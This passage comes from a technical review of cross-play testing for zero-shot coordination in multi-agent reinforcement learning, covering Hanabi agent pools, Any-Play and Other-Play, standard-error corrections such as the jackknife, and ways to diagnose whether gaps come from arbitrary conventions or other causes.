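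The implementations were also more alike than those of separate firms would be, because one team wrote them all by changing known details of the same base method. Independent programmers would have to interpret the description, and Other-Play requires them to supply the game's symmetries. Two firms that listed different symmetries would shuffle their training partners in different ways. Wolski and colleagues also note that they tested only one game, one base method and one algorithm for zero-shot coordination, and that the answer could differ for others.

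### Different algorithms

Lucas and Allen gave the widest test its formal definition. Write $\pi \sim \alpha$ for a policy from one run of algorithm $\alpha$, and let $C$ be the set of algorithms under test. For two players, and with $\pi$ and $\pi'$ from independent runs, the two kinds of cross-play score are:

$$\mathrm{XP}_{\text{intra}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \alpha,\; \pi' \sim \alpha}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right]$$

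$$\mathrm{XP}_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \alpha,\; \pi' \sim \beta,\; \beta \in C \setminus \{\alpha\}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right]$$

Intra-algorithm cross-play pairs agents from the same algorithm. Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs an agent from algorithm $\alpha$ with agents from every other algorithm in the set. Before these terms were defined, a Hanabi competition in 2018 and 2019 had one track in which agents played with copies of themselves and another in which they played with other entrants' agents. The winning score was 20.6 in the first track and 13.2 in the second.

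Lucas and Allen also proposed a training method for the wider test, called Any-Play (AP). It gives the two players different roles. At the start of each game, one player, the specialiser, receives a random whole number $z$ between 1 and $N$. The other, the accommodator, does not see the number and tries to guess it from the way the specialiser plays. Both receive the reward

$$r = r_{\text{Hanabi}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid o)$$

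where $q(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the accommodator gives to the correct number after its observations $o$, and $\lambda$ here is just the weight of the bonus. The bonus encourages the specialiser to play in a recognisably different style for each number, while the ordinary reward encourages every style to score well. The accommodator learns to play with all of them, and it is the only one of the two that Lucas and Allen tested. In most of their Hanabi agents $N$ was 64, and in the rest it was 16.

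The experiment used 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms, with 2,500 games for each of the 16,384 ordered pairings, or about 41 million games. Lucas and Allen trained 24 agents with Any-Play and obtained the other 104 from earlier researchers. Independent Q-learning (IQL) and value decomposition networks (VDN) are ordinary self-play methods. Off-belief learning (OBL) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them. That policy is random at the first level of training, and at each later level it is the agent from the level before. Separate runs of OBL end with almost the same policy.

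| Algorithm | Self-play | Intra-algorithm | Inter-algorithm | Only with IQL, VDN and SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + OP | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + AP | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
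| SAD + AUX + AP | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

OBL had the highest intra-algorithm score and the lowest inter-algorithm score. Its agents played as well with other OBL agents as with themselves, but lost 19 points on average when paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Any-Play combined with the auxiliary task had the highest inter-algorithm score, but lost some self-play performance. Part of that loss may come from the test itself, which pairs two copies of the accommodator even though it never trained with a copy of itself.

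Across the nine algorithms, Lucas and Allen found a correlation of only 0.24 between intra- and inter-algorithm scores, but this low figure is almost entirely due to OBL. Without OBL, the correlation is 0.95. The other eight algorithms are related methods, and those whose runs were most compatible with each other also tended to do best with other algorithms. OBL had the fewest related methods in the pool.

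### Why the score changes with the pool

An inter-algorithm score is a weighted average. Let $K(\alpha, \beta)$ be the average score of agents from $\alpha$ with agents from $\beta$, and let $w_\beta$ be the share of partners that come from $\beta$. Then

$$\mathrm{XP}_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \sum_{\beta \neq \alpha} w_\beta \, K(\alpha, \beta)$$

The values of $K$ come from the games, but the tester sets the weights by choosing which agents to include. So one algorithm ranks above another in every possible pool only if it does better with every kind of partner.

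The three-action game from the previous section illustrates this. Agent X always chooses action 1 and agent Y always chooses the safe action 3. A share $p$ of the partners choose action 1 and the rest choose action 2. X gets 2 from each match and −2 from each mismatch, so it averages $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$, while Y always gets 1. X ranks higher only when $p$ is above 3/4, so a tester could reverse the ranking by adding more partners of one kind.

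The same thing happens in the Hanabi data. OBL averaged 1.0 with IQL, VDN and SAD agents and 5.2 with the whole pool, so it must have averaged about 8 with the other five algorithms. SAD + AUX + OP averaged 5.6 with the first three and about 18 with the other five. Lucas and Allen computed the score with only the first three because a pool full of methods designed for play with strangers might favour such methods. But narrowing the pool cannot make the result neutral, because the three remaining methods all produce agents with their own conventions. SAD agents average 4.5 even with each other, so agents trained by any method score badly with these partners.

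Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen obtained from others, 92 build on VDN and 74 use SAD, so many of the methods compared with OBL were paired with agents trained in similar ways. Lucas and Allen considered whether this gave their own method, Any-Play, an unfair advantage. They argued that it may have been a disadvantage, since plain SAD does worse in this pool than IQL or VDN. That argument is fair when Any-Play is compared with other methods built on SAD. It is less convincing for the comparison with OBL, which does not use SAD and supplied only five of the 128 agents.

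A later test used a different pool. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* collected publicly available Hanabi agents, including five that follow handwritten rules, one that searches ahead, and learning agents from the families above. Every agent played 125 games with every other in each order. The pool had no agents that imitate people, because their developers had not released them. Three of the methods also appear in Lucas and Allen's results:

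| Method | Intra, 2022 pool | Inter, 2022 pool | Intra, 2025 pool | Inter, 2025 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL (level 5 in 2022, level 4 in 2025) | 24.2 | 5.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 22.1 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| SAD + AUX + AP | 20.4 | 14.2 | 22.0 | 16.1 |

The intra-algorithm scores differ by less than 2 points between the two tests, but OBL's inter-algorithm score more than doubled. Other-Play also moved slightly ahead of Any-Play, though the 0.3 difference may be noise. OBL still scored lower than both with other algorithms. It is unclear which partners account for OBL's improvement. The 2025 pool contained four levels of OBL, and counting each level as a separate algorithm would raise the inter-algorithm average of all four.

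OBL's levels show the same conflict between the two tests. Level 4 scored higher than level 2 when paired with agents from its own algorithm (23.9 to 23.3), but lower with agents from other algorithms (13.5 to 14.8). SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions, scored 23.3 with itself and 10.4 with the others. An agent that plays in a recognisably human way can therefore get a low inter-algorithm score if few of its partners play that way.

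The 2025 study acknowledges that a different selection of agents could have changed how well inter-algorithm scores matched people's opinions of the agents, and that a principled choice of pool would need its own justification. Yu and colleagues raise a similar concern that the algorithms in a test may not represent all the algorithms an agent could meet. This concern applies to their own inter-algorithm scores, for which they tested versions of IQL with VDN and SAD agents, and versions of VDN with IQL and SAD agents. Readers can compare two versions of IQL, but a version of IQL and a version of VDN faced different partners.

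### Should partners share an algorithm?

Researchers disagree about which of these tests suits zero-shot coordination. Wolski and colleagues hold that designers are allowed to agree on an algorithm in advance, like the car firms in Hu and colleagues' example. On this view, OBL passed the test, because the agents of any two firms that adopt it score about 24 together, and the score of 5.2 comes from pairing OBL with agents whose makers ignored the agreement.

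The case for intra-algorithm tests is strongest where tasks keep changing and firms can still agree on a learning algorithm. For a single known game, such firms would often do better to share a finished agent or a list of conventions, and then they would not need zero-shot coordination. But a list of conventions covers only the situations its writers thought of, while firms can apply a learning rule again to a new task.

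Lucas and Allen reply that nothing guarantees such an agreement in the real world. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a warehouse that buys robots from two companies and has boxes that take three robots to lift. Each company may train all its own robots in the same way, but a mixed team still has to lift the box. Wang and colleagues trained teams with five common algorithms and found incompatible conventions both between teams from the same algorithm and between teams from different ones. A high intra-algorithm score would not show whether the two companies' robots can work together.

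In the wider test, some partners follow codes that no newcomer could work out, a problem Cui and colleagues raised about ad hoc teamwork. A pool full of such partners limits every agent to a low score, and differences between scores may reflect which codes an agent happens to share. In Lucas and Allen's test with IQL, VDN and SAD, the best method scored only 7.4 out of 25. There is also no strong reason to think that people resemble a collection of self-play agents. In the 2025 study, participants rated the OBL agents above the two agents with the highest inter-algorithm scores.

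What should differ between the paired agents depends on what the agent is for. A group proposing a common standard needs agents that share one algorithm but come from different runs, networks and implementations. A company whose product will meet other companies' products needs partner agents like those products, in roughly the proportions it expects to meet. When nobody knows those proportions, the researcher can publish the average score for every pair of algorithms, as Forkel and colleagues did for every pair of bonus sizes. Readers can then weight the scores to fit their own case.

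## How many training runs are needed and how large the error is

Even a well-chosen pool is only a sample of the runs that the algorithm could have produced, so a researcher who repeated the whole experiment with new seeds would get a different cross-play score. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary across such repeats, and in many published tables it is far too low.

### Why more games cannot replace more runs

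Leaving seat order aside, the score of runs $i$ and $j$ together has four parts:

$$M_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + c_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all pairs of runs the algorithm could produce, which is what the tester wants to know. The term $a_i$ is how much better or worse than average run $i$ does with partners in general, and $c_{ij}$ is how well this particular pair happens to fit together. The noise comes from chance events within the $N$ games, such as the order of the cards. If the parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the cross-play score is

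$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma_c^2}{S(S-1)} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{S(S-1)N}$$

where $\sigma_a$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the run effects, the pair effects and the score of a single game.

The number of games appears only in the last term, so playing more games doesn't change the other two. In Hanabi, with 12 runs and 10,000 games per cell, the last term adds at most 0.01 points to the standard error. When differences between runs account for most of the error, halving it takes four times as many runs.

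Social scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a new leader who changes one country's relations with every other country. Treating each changed relationship as a separate event counts the change of leader many times. When a dataset follows the same countries over time, they advise focusing mainly on the number of countries, not the length of the period. In a cross-play test, the runs correspond to the countries and repeated games to the years.

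### The usual error and a corrected one

Most researchers calculate the standard error as if the off-diagonal cells were independent measurements:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{usual}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S(S-1)} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \neq j}(M_{ij} - \mathrm{XP})^2}{S(S-1) - 1}}$$

Each run fills a row and a column of the matrix. With 12 runs, every run appears in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells, so one poor run lowers the scores in all 22. The two cells for each pair of runs also usually have similar scores.

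Forkel and colleagues point out that this dependence does not bias the cross-play average. Each off-diagonal cell is an unbiased estimate of $\mu$, so their average is also unbiased, whether or not the cells are independent. The usual standard error assumes independence, so it is generally wrong.

Their correction uses each run in only one pairing. With two players, $S$ runs form $m = S/2$ separate pairs. If $x_k$ is the score of pair $k$, averaged over both seat orders, then

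$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_k \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \hat{\mu})^2}{m-1}}$$

The pairs share no runs, so the ordinary formula for the error is valid. But the sample is smaller, because 12 runs give only six pairs, or four teams in a three-player game.

Wolski and colleagues used this method to compare implementations. In one implementation, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest, and the researchers argue that such runs would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings in a full matrix. However, a full matrix gives weak runs no more weight in the average than separate pairs are expected to. Every run has seven partners, and 18 of the 28 pairs (64%) include a weak run, which is also the expected share when the eight runs are split at random into four pairs. Separate pairs are still useful because they make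 the error estimate valid.

### Keeping the full matrix

A tester can also keep the full average, which uses all the data, and calculate the error by treating whole runs as the units. The jackknife does this by leaving out one run at a time:

1. Delete row $i$ and column $i$, and average the remaining off-diagonal cells to get $\mathrm{XP}_{(-i)}$.
2. Repeat this for every run.
3. Combine the results:

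$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{jack}} = \sqrt{\frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{i}\left(\mathrm{XP}_{(-i)} - \mathrm{XP}\right)^2}$$

*On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) proves that the jackknife, which leaves out one node at a time, gives a variance estimate that is on average at least as large as the true variance under a standard model of random networks. The same is true for an average over pairs of independent runs. A tester can also apply the jackknife to the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by leaving out one run at a time and recomputing both averages. This is better than combining separate error estimates for the two averages, because the same runs produce both.

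The bootstrap draws $S$ runs at random with replacement, builds a new matrix from their rows and columns, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting averages is the standard error. When a run is drawn twice, the new matrix has cells that pair it with itself, and these must not hold its self-play score. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes a version for comparing pairs of images, called the vertex bootstrap, that fills such cells with randomly chosen comparisons from the original data. In large samples this version gives the correct mean and variance, while two other resampling schemes the paper considers do not. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, prove more generally that bootstraps adapted to paired data converge.

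These guarantees are weakest for small samples. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, Aronow and colleagues found that error estimates were far too small when they ignored that pairs can share a member. Their own formula, which accounts for this, became quite reliable at about 50 to 100 units. Few cross-play studies have that many runs of one method.

### One bad run in twelve

Suppose a tester trains 12 runs. One run scores 0 with every partner, and all the other pairs score 20. Of the 132 off-diagonal cells, 110 are 20 and 22 are 0, so the cross-play score is 2,200/132, or 16.7.

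In the jackknife, leaving out the bad run raises the average to 20, a change of 3.33. Leaving out any of the other 11 lowers it to 16.36, a change of 0.30. The squared changes add up to 12.12, and multiplying by 11/12 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.3.

| Method | Cross-play score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula, 132 cells | 16.7 | 0.65 |
| Six separate pairs | 16.7 | 3.3 |
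| Jackknife over runs | 16.7 | 3.3 |

The usual error estimate is about five times too small. If each new run has a 1 in 12 chance of being bad, the cross-play score would have a standard deviation of 2.9 across many repeats of the experiment. Around 60% of those repeats would give a score outside the usual 95% interval, which runs from about 15.4 to 17.9.

About 35% of repeats would contain no bad run. In those repeats, every pair would score 20 and all three methods would give a standard error of 0, because no formula can account for a kind of failure that is missing from the sample.

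### Dropping the worst model

Real matrices can closely resemble this example. In their 2020 Hanabi test, Hu and colleagues reported each method's average cross-play score with and without its worst model. These two averages are enough to calculate the removed model's average score with its 11 partners. The difference between them is also a minimum for the jackknife error, which is never smaller than the change caused by leaving out any one run.

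| Method | All 12 models | Without the worst | Worst model's average | Published error | Jackknife error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 0.0 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| SAD + OP | 15.32 | 18.28 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.96 |
| SAD + AUX | 17.65 | 21.09 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.44 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 22.07 | 22.49 | 20.0 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

SAD + OP and SAD + AUX each had one model that scored almost nothing with any partner, and the true error for each method is probably at least four times the published one. This estimate treats the 12 models as draws from a single source, a simplification, since they had four different network designs. Even so, the 2.3-point lead of SAD + AUX over SAD + OP is too small to show which is better. The almost 20-point difference between plain SAD and the full combination is far too large to be due to chance.

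Hu and colleagues published the average with and without the lowest-scoring model, so readers can see how much the result depends on that model. Reporting only the higher average would be misleading, because the excluded model may have nothing wrong with it and just follow a less common convention. If three runs share one convention and the fourth follows another, removing the fourth eliminates the gap and hides the difference in conventions that the test is meant to find.

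Some designers would train several agents and discard any odd ones before release. This selection is part of their method, so the test should repeat it. Each simulated designer trains a separate batch and keeps one agent by a fixed rule, and the kept agents then play each other. A test with ten designers and batches of four would take 40 training runs.

### Two conventions and too few runs

Suppose an algorithm produces two incompatible conventions with equal probability. Two runs score 20 if they share a convention and 0 if they don't, so the true cross-play score is 10. Four runs all follow the same convention with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$, in which case every entry in the matrix is 20 and the tester sees no gap between self-play and cross-play. With eight runs, the probability falls to 1/128.

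A rarer convention is much easier to miss:

| Share of runs with the rarer convention | True cross-play score | Chance that 4 runs all agree | 8 runs | 12 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 6 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 32% | 10% | 3% | 11 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 66% | 43% | 28% | 29 |

With four runs and two equally common conventions, the error estimate is also unreliable. The runs can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, which gives cross-play scores of 20, 10 or 6.7. The score's true standard deviation across repeats is 4.1, but the jackknife error is 10 after a 3–1 split and 0 after either of the others, so the estimated error is zero in half of all repeats. The corrected method has the same problem, because its two pairs often get the same score by chance.

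The full matrix has a clear advantage when there are more runs. With eight runs, its average has a true standard error of 1.9, compared with 5.0 for the average of four separate pairs. The difference is large in this example because neither convention is better with partners in general, so each new pairing adds information. In the example with one bad run, the two averages would be almost equally precise.

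When scores cluster at a few values, the average is also a poor description of a typical pair. Here the true average is 10, but no pair scores close to 10. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yōkai also tend to cluster, and they argue that a test needs enough runs to capture every cluster. Publishing the whole matrix, with runs that play well together placed side by side, lets readers see whether an average of 10 comes from pairs that all score about 10 or from a mix of very high and very low scores.

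### Choosing by cross-play and reporting the same score

Choosing a method by its cross-play score inflates that score, especially when samples are small. If ten training settings are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will be about 3 points too high on average. Training new runs, as Forkel and colleagues did, corrects this, but playing more games with the same agents does not.

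An agent chosen by its cross-play score should be tested with partners that had no part in the choice. Estimating how well the algorithm does still requires the average over all runs. Hu and colleagues used cross-play scores to pick both bots for their trial with people. The SAD bot, from that method's original release, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, while the SAD agents in Hu and colleagues' own matrix averaged 2.52. The two pools are different, so selection may explain only part of the gap, but the bot was clearly not a typical SAD agent by the standard of that matrix.

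### What the runs cost

The number of runs in published tests depends largely on how much compute training takes. Wolski and colleagues give this as their reason for stopping at eight runs per implementation. Forkel and colleagues used 48 runs per setting in Overcooked and 16 in Yōkai, but only four in most of their Hanabi tests. A two-player Hanabi run took over 40 hours, a five-player run more than 100, and a full off-belief learning run more than 240.

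Although Forkel and colleagues had criticized the usual standard error, they used it for their main Hanabi table, citing the cost and the need to match earlier papers. With a small entropy bonus, four two-player runs gave a cross-play score of 15.45 with a standard error of 1.89. Counting the two seat orders of each pair as one measurement would raise the error to about 2.8, if both orders scored alike. Even then, the score is clearly lower than the 24.45 they measured with a larger bonus.

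They also claim a record score of 24.45, above the previous best of 24.30, and say the improvement appears significant. The published errors are 0.02 and 0.01. The difference would still be convincing if both errors were twice as large, but not if they were five times as large, as in the example with one bad run. All four runs also played well together, but if one run in ten would learn an incompatible convention, there is a 66% chance that four runs would miss it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 29 runs, or more than 1,100 hours of training for this method and almost 7,000 for off-belief learning.

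## When a gap shows arbitrary conventions and when it has another cause

Enough runs can confirm that a gap is real, but they do not show what caused it. Arbitrary conventions cause the gap in the lever game, and researchers usually infer the same cause elsewhere. But Gessler and colleagues point to two others: weak runs, and partners who lead an agent into situations it never encountered in training. Agents deliberately trained to be incompatible raise a further problem, since they can learn to sabotage any game with a partner they did not train with.

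Symmetry is the best place to start, because a mathematical result links it directly to the cross-play score.

### The Other-Play value

Hu and colleagues measure how far a joint policy depends on labels by relabelling only one of its players. Let $\Phi$ be the set of the game's symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. The Other-Play value of a joint policy $\pi$ is the team's expected score when a random symmetry, with all symmetries equally likely, relabels the second player:

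$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

In the game with ten equal levers, a team that always pulls lever 3 has an Other-Play value of 0.1, because randomly reordering the levers leaves the second player on lever 3 one time in ten. Independent runs also average 0.1 in cross-play. In Proposition 1 of their paper, Hu and colleagues explain why the two numbers agree.

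1. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score, because a symmetry leaves the game as it was: $J(\pi^1, \pi^2) = J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2))$.
2. The Other-Play value therefore stays the same if a second random symmetry, $\phi_1$, relabels both players in every game:

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2))\right]$$

3. Whatever $\phi_1$ is, combining it with a random $\phi_2$ gives every symmetry with equal probability. The second player's labels are thus completely random and unrelated to the first player's, so $\phi_2$ alone can replace the combination:

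$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right]$$

The last line is the expected score of two players with separately shuffled labels. Forkel and colleagues use this form as their definition, since it extends to any number of players.

If all runs learn the same strategy apart from its labels, and training is equally likely to end with each labelling, pairing two independent runs has the same effect as shuffling the two players' labels separately. The expected cross-play score then equals the Other-Play value. Hu and colleagues argue that any learning rule must produce all labellings equally often, because the game gives its states and actions no names. But real programs number the actions. A program that resolves ties in favour of the lowest number, or starts every run from the same network weights, could push all the runs towards one labelling.

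### Splitting the gap

A short derivation from Proposition 1 splits the gap into two parts. Write OP for the average Other-Play value of the runs in the matrix. Subtracting OP from the self-play score and adding it back gives

$$\mathrm{SP} - \mathrm{XP} = \underbrace{(\mathrm{SP} - \mathrm{OP})}_{\text{symmetry loss}} + \underbrace{(\mathrm{OP} - \mathrm{XP})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The symmetry loss is the drop in a team's score when its players no longer share labels. It cannot be negative for a joint policy with the best possible self-play score, because no relabelled pairing can score higher. The remainder, which is the rest of the gap, has an expected value of zero if the runs differ only in randomly chosen labels. It is positive if the runs also differ in other ways that lower their scores when paired, and negative if they are biased towards the same labelling.

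The cat/dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* illustrates the distinction. In Forkel and colleagues' version, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on, leave it off, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob sees the light, or the pet if Alice showed it. He then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or takes 1 point without guessing.

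Two joint policies score the maximum of 10. In one, "on" means cat and "off" means dog, and the other reverses these meanings. Swapping cat and dog throughout the game, without changing the light, is a symmetry that turns either convention into the other. Partners with opposite conventions always guess wrong and score −10, so each convention has an Other-Play value of (10 − 10)/2 = 0. If Alice always shows the pet, the team scores 7 however the pets are labeled, so this policy's Other-Play value is also 7.

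| Four runs | SP | OP | XP | Gap | Symmetry loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three use one convention, one uses the other | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two use each convention | 10 | 0 | −3.33 | 13.33 | 10 | 3.33 |
| All four use the same convention | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| All four show the pet | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 3–1 split, the symmetry loss accounts for the whole gap. With a 2–2 split, each run shares its convention with only one of its three partners, so eight of the twelve off-diagonal cells are −10. This leaves a remainder of 3.33, although the runs still differ only in their labels. The remainder averages zero over all the ways in which four random runs can split, so a small remainder from a few runs is weak evidence of another cause.

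When all four runs use the same convention, the gap disappears, but every team still depends completely on its convention. Four runs can easily agree by chance. For 20 runs the probability is about 1 in 500,000, so if they all agree, the tester should look for something in the code that favours one labelling. In *Off-Belief Learning*, where showing the pet takes 5 off the score, the self-play runs showed no such bias, and about half learned each convention. The off-belief agents all showed the pet and scored 5 with any other off-belief agent.

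*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same game to language models in words and argues that independent agents cannot agree on a convention within a single round. This is true if the agents share no associations. But a written description has to name one animal first, and two models that both match the first animal with "on" would score 10 together. Their remainder would be negative because of the wording, which isn't part of the game's rules.

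A negative remainder can also arise without a shared bias. Suppose that in a large pool for the three-action game used earlier, half the runs choose the safe action and the other half split equally between the two risky ones. Self-play is 1.5, the average Other-Play value is 0.5 and cross-play is 0.75, so the remainder is −0.25. Safe runs score 1 with every partner, so pairing risky runs with them avoids many clashes.

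### Testing by relabelling

To estimate the Other-Play value, the tester has each run play with its own partner while a program shuffles the second player's labels at the start of every game. In Hanabi, the program picks one of the 120 orderings of the five colours and translates the colours in everything the second player observes and in every hint that player gives. The test needs no further training and takes about as many games as filling in the diagonal of the matrix. It can also expose a convention in a single run, whereas cross-play needs at least two runs that disagree.

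Also shuffling labels in the off-diagonal cells shows where a remainder comes from. In the cat/dog game, cross-play with shuffled labels has an expected score of 0 for any mix of the two conventions, so the remainders of 3.33 and −10 come entirely from the labels the agents happened to learn. In the three-action pool, shuffling leaves cross-play at 0.75, so the remainder comes from differences in strategy.

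When two Hanabi runs play badly together, the tester can try every reordering of the colours for one of them. If some reordering restores the score to nearly the self-play level, the two runs follow the same strategy with different colour labels. If none does, they differ in some other way. At the speed Forkel and colleagues report, playing 5,000 games for each of the 120 reorderings would take about 30 seconds. Because the best reordering is picked from 120 noisy averages, the tester should confirm its score with new games.

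These tests can only use known symmetries. Finding them is easy in Hanabi but harder in Overcooked, where the symmetries depend on the kitchen layout, as Gessler and colleagues note. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses an algorithm to learn a broader set of transformations, including policy equivalences that are not relabellings. Hanabi policies trained with 11 of these transformations had an average Other-Play value of 23.59 over the same set, and 23.34 when the transformations were applied to the policies themselves. A tester who includes such transformations counts more of the gap as symmetry loss and less as remainder. But Forkel and colleagues caution that the learned symmetries are approximate and that the algorithm may miss some exact ones.

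Relabelling also misses habits that an agent never uses with its own partner. Forkel and colleagues trained cat/dog agents with entropy bonuses of different sizes and had them play greedily. With bonuses from 7.5 to 7.9, Alice always showed the pet, but Bob would still guess a particular animal if he saw the light on or off. Such a team scores 7 under any relabelling. Bob's habit matters only with an Alice who uses the light, and the matrix revealed it because it paired agents trained with different bonuses.

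### Conventions that relabelling cannot find

A positive remainder may still come from arbitrary conventions. The SAD + OP agents in the 2020 Hanabi matrix were trained to maximise their Other-Play value, so most of their 8.61-point gap should be remainder if that training succeeded. At least one of these agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled.

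The layout of the matrix gives the first clue to the cause of a gap. When the cause is arbitrary conventions, placing compatible runs side by side shows blocks of high scores with low scores between them. A weak run has low scores across its whole row and column, including its own diagonal cell, and can produce a gap without any convention. In the earlier example of one bad run in twelve, cross-play was 16.7. If that run also scores 0 with itself and the others score 20 with themselves, self-play is 18.3. Self-play is higher because the weak run fills one in twelve of the diagonal cells but one in six of the others.

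Blocks show which runs fail when paired, but not why. To see what an agent had learned, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 of its self-play games and tabulated how often it answered each of its partner's actions with each of its own on the next turn. The published tables have a row for each of the five colour hints and five rank hints, and a column for discarding or playing each of the five cards. For each method, they compared the agent that had the highest cross-play score with its worst partner. The tables for the two SAD agents were very different, and the conflicting colour hint described earlier came from this comparison.

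These tables can also help separate broken symmetries from other conventions. If an agent responds to one colour differently from the rest, it has broken the colour symmetry, and the table shows this without a second run. If it responds to all five colours alike but differently from another run, shuffling the colours cannot detect the conflict between the two runs. A table that covers only the last action and averages over whole games will miss some conventions. Hu and colleagues found that their SAD + OP agent often gave a colour hint and then clarified it with a rank hint, a two-part message that a table of single replies would blur.

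The rate of agreement that Yu and colleagues measured, which they call conditional policy similarity, covers every decision in a game. For an agent $\pi$ with training partner $\pi_p$ and new partner $\pi_o$, it is

$$S_{\pi}(\pi_o, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, \pi_o)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_o(\tau) = \pi_p(\tau)\}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a history from a game between the agent and its new partner, and the bracket is 1 if the two partners' moves match and 0 otherwise. The measure therefore ignores disagreements about situations that the agent and its new partner never reach.

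Two agents with low similarity can still work well together. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk by different routes. Cooks from these teams can swap partners without losing points. The strong correlation that Yu and colleagues found between similarity and cross-play in Hanabi may therefore be weaker in games with many harmless ways to do the same thing.

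The individual disagreements are more useful for diagnosis than the average. If they cluster after one kind of hint, that hint is a likely source of conflict. The tester can check by making the new partner play the training partner's move in those situations only. If the score recovers, the loss occurred because the two partners read the hint differently.

Yu and colleagues also tested two remedies, and the results are evidence about the cause of the gap. One was Other-Play, and the other replaced a fifth of the training partner's moves with random ones during the last 100 of 500 training epochs. Each average below comes from ten Hanabi runs, with agents paired with agents from other runs of the same method.

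| Base method | Cross-play, unchanged | With Other-Play | With random partner moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 11.93 | 15.72 |
| VDN | 7.70 | 6.11 | 11.38 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 11.35 | 14.70 |

If broken colour symmetry caused most of the gap, Other-Play should have raised these scores, as it did for SAD in Hu and colleagues' test, but all three fell. The individual drops are not convincing, because the published standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.1 points and probably too small. Other-Play may also need longer training than the others, since each agent has to learn to play with partners under many labellings. Still, random moves, which have nothing to do with colour, helped in all three cases. They make it harder to rely on a precise code, but they also lead the agent into situations its usual partner would never create.

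### Situations that never came up in training

Gessler and colleagues isolate this cause in a variant of the cat/dog game called the Button Game. Alice sees the pet and must press one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and the pet determines which one lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Bob can identify the pet from the bulb whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a convention.

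Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in self-play, each pair consisting of an Alice and a Bob. The agents did well with their own partners but failed with others, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten self-play Alices.

The relabelling test would be misleading here. The buttons are interchangeable, so an Alice who always presses the same one has broken a symmetry. With ten buttons, and Bobs who guess right half the time when they see an unfamiliar bulb, the Other-Play value and the expected cross-play score would both be 1. The whole gap of 9 would count as symmetry loss, even though Bob has not learned conflicting meanings for the other bulbs and just has no experience with them. A large symmetry loss shows that a team relies on shared labels, but not that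 two teams' conventions conflict.

To separate the two explanations, the tester can train the agents on a wider range of situations and measure the gap again. Gessler and colleagues did this for the original Overcooked:

1. They had every pair of runs play together and saved every tenth state of the kitchen.
2. They trained each run with its own partner as usual, but started each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
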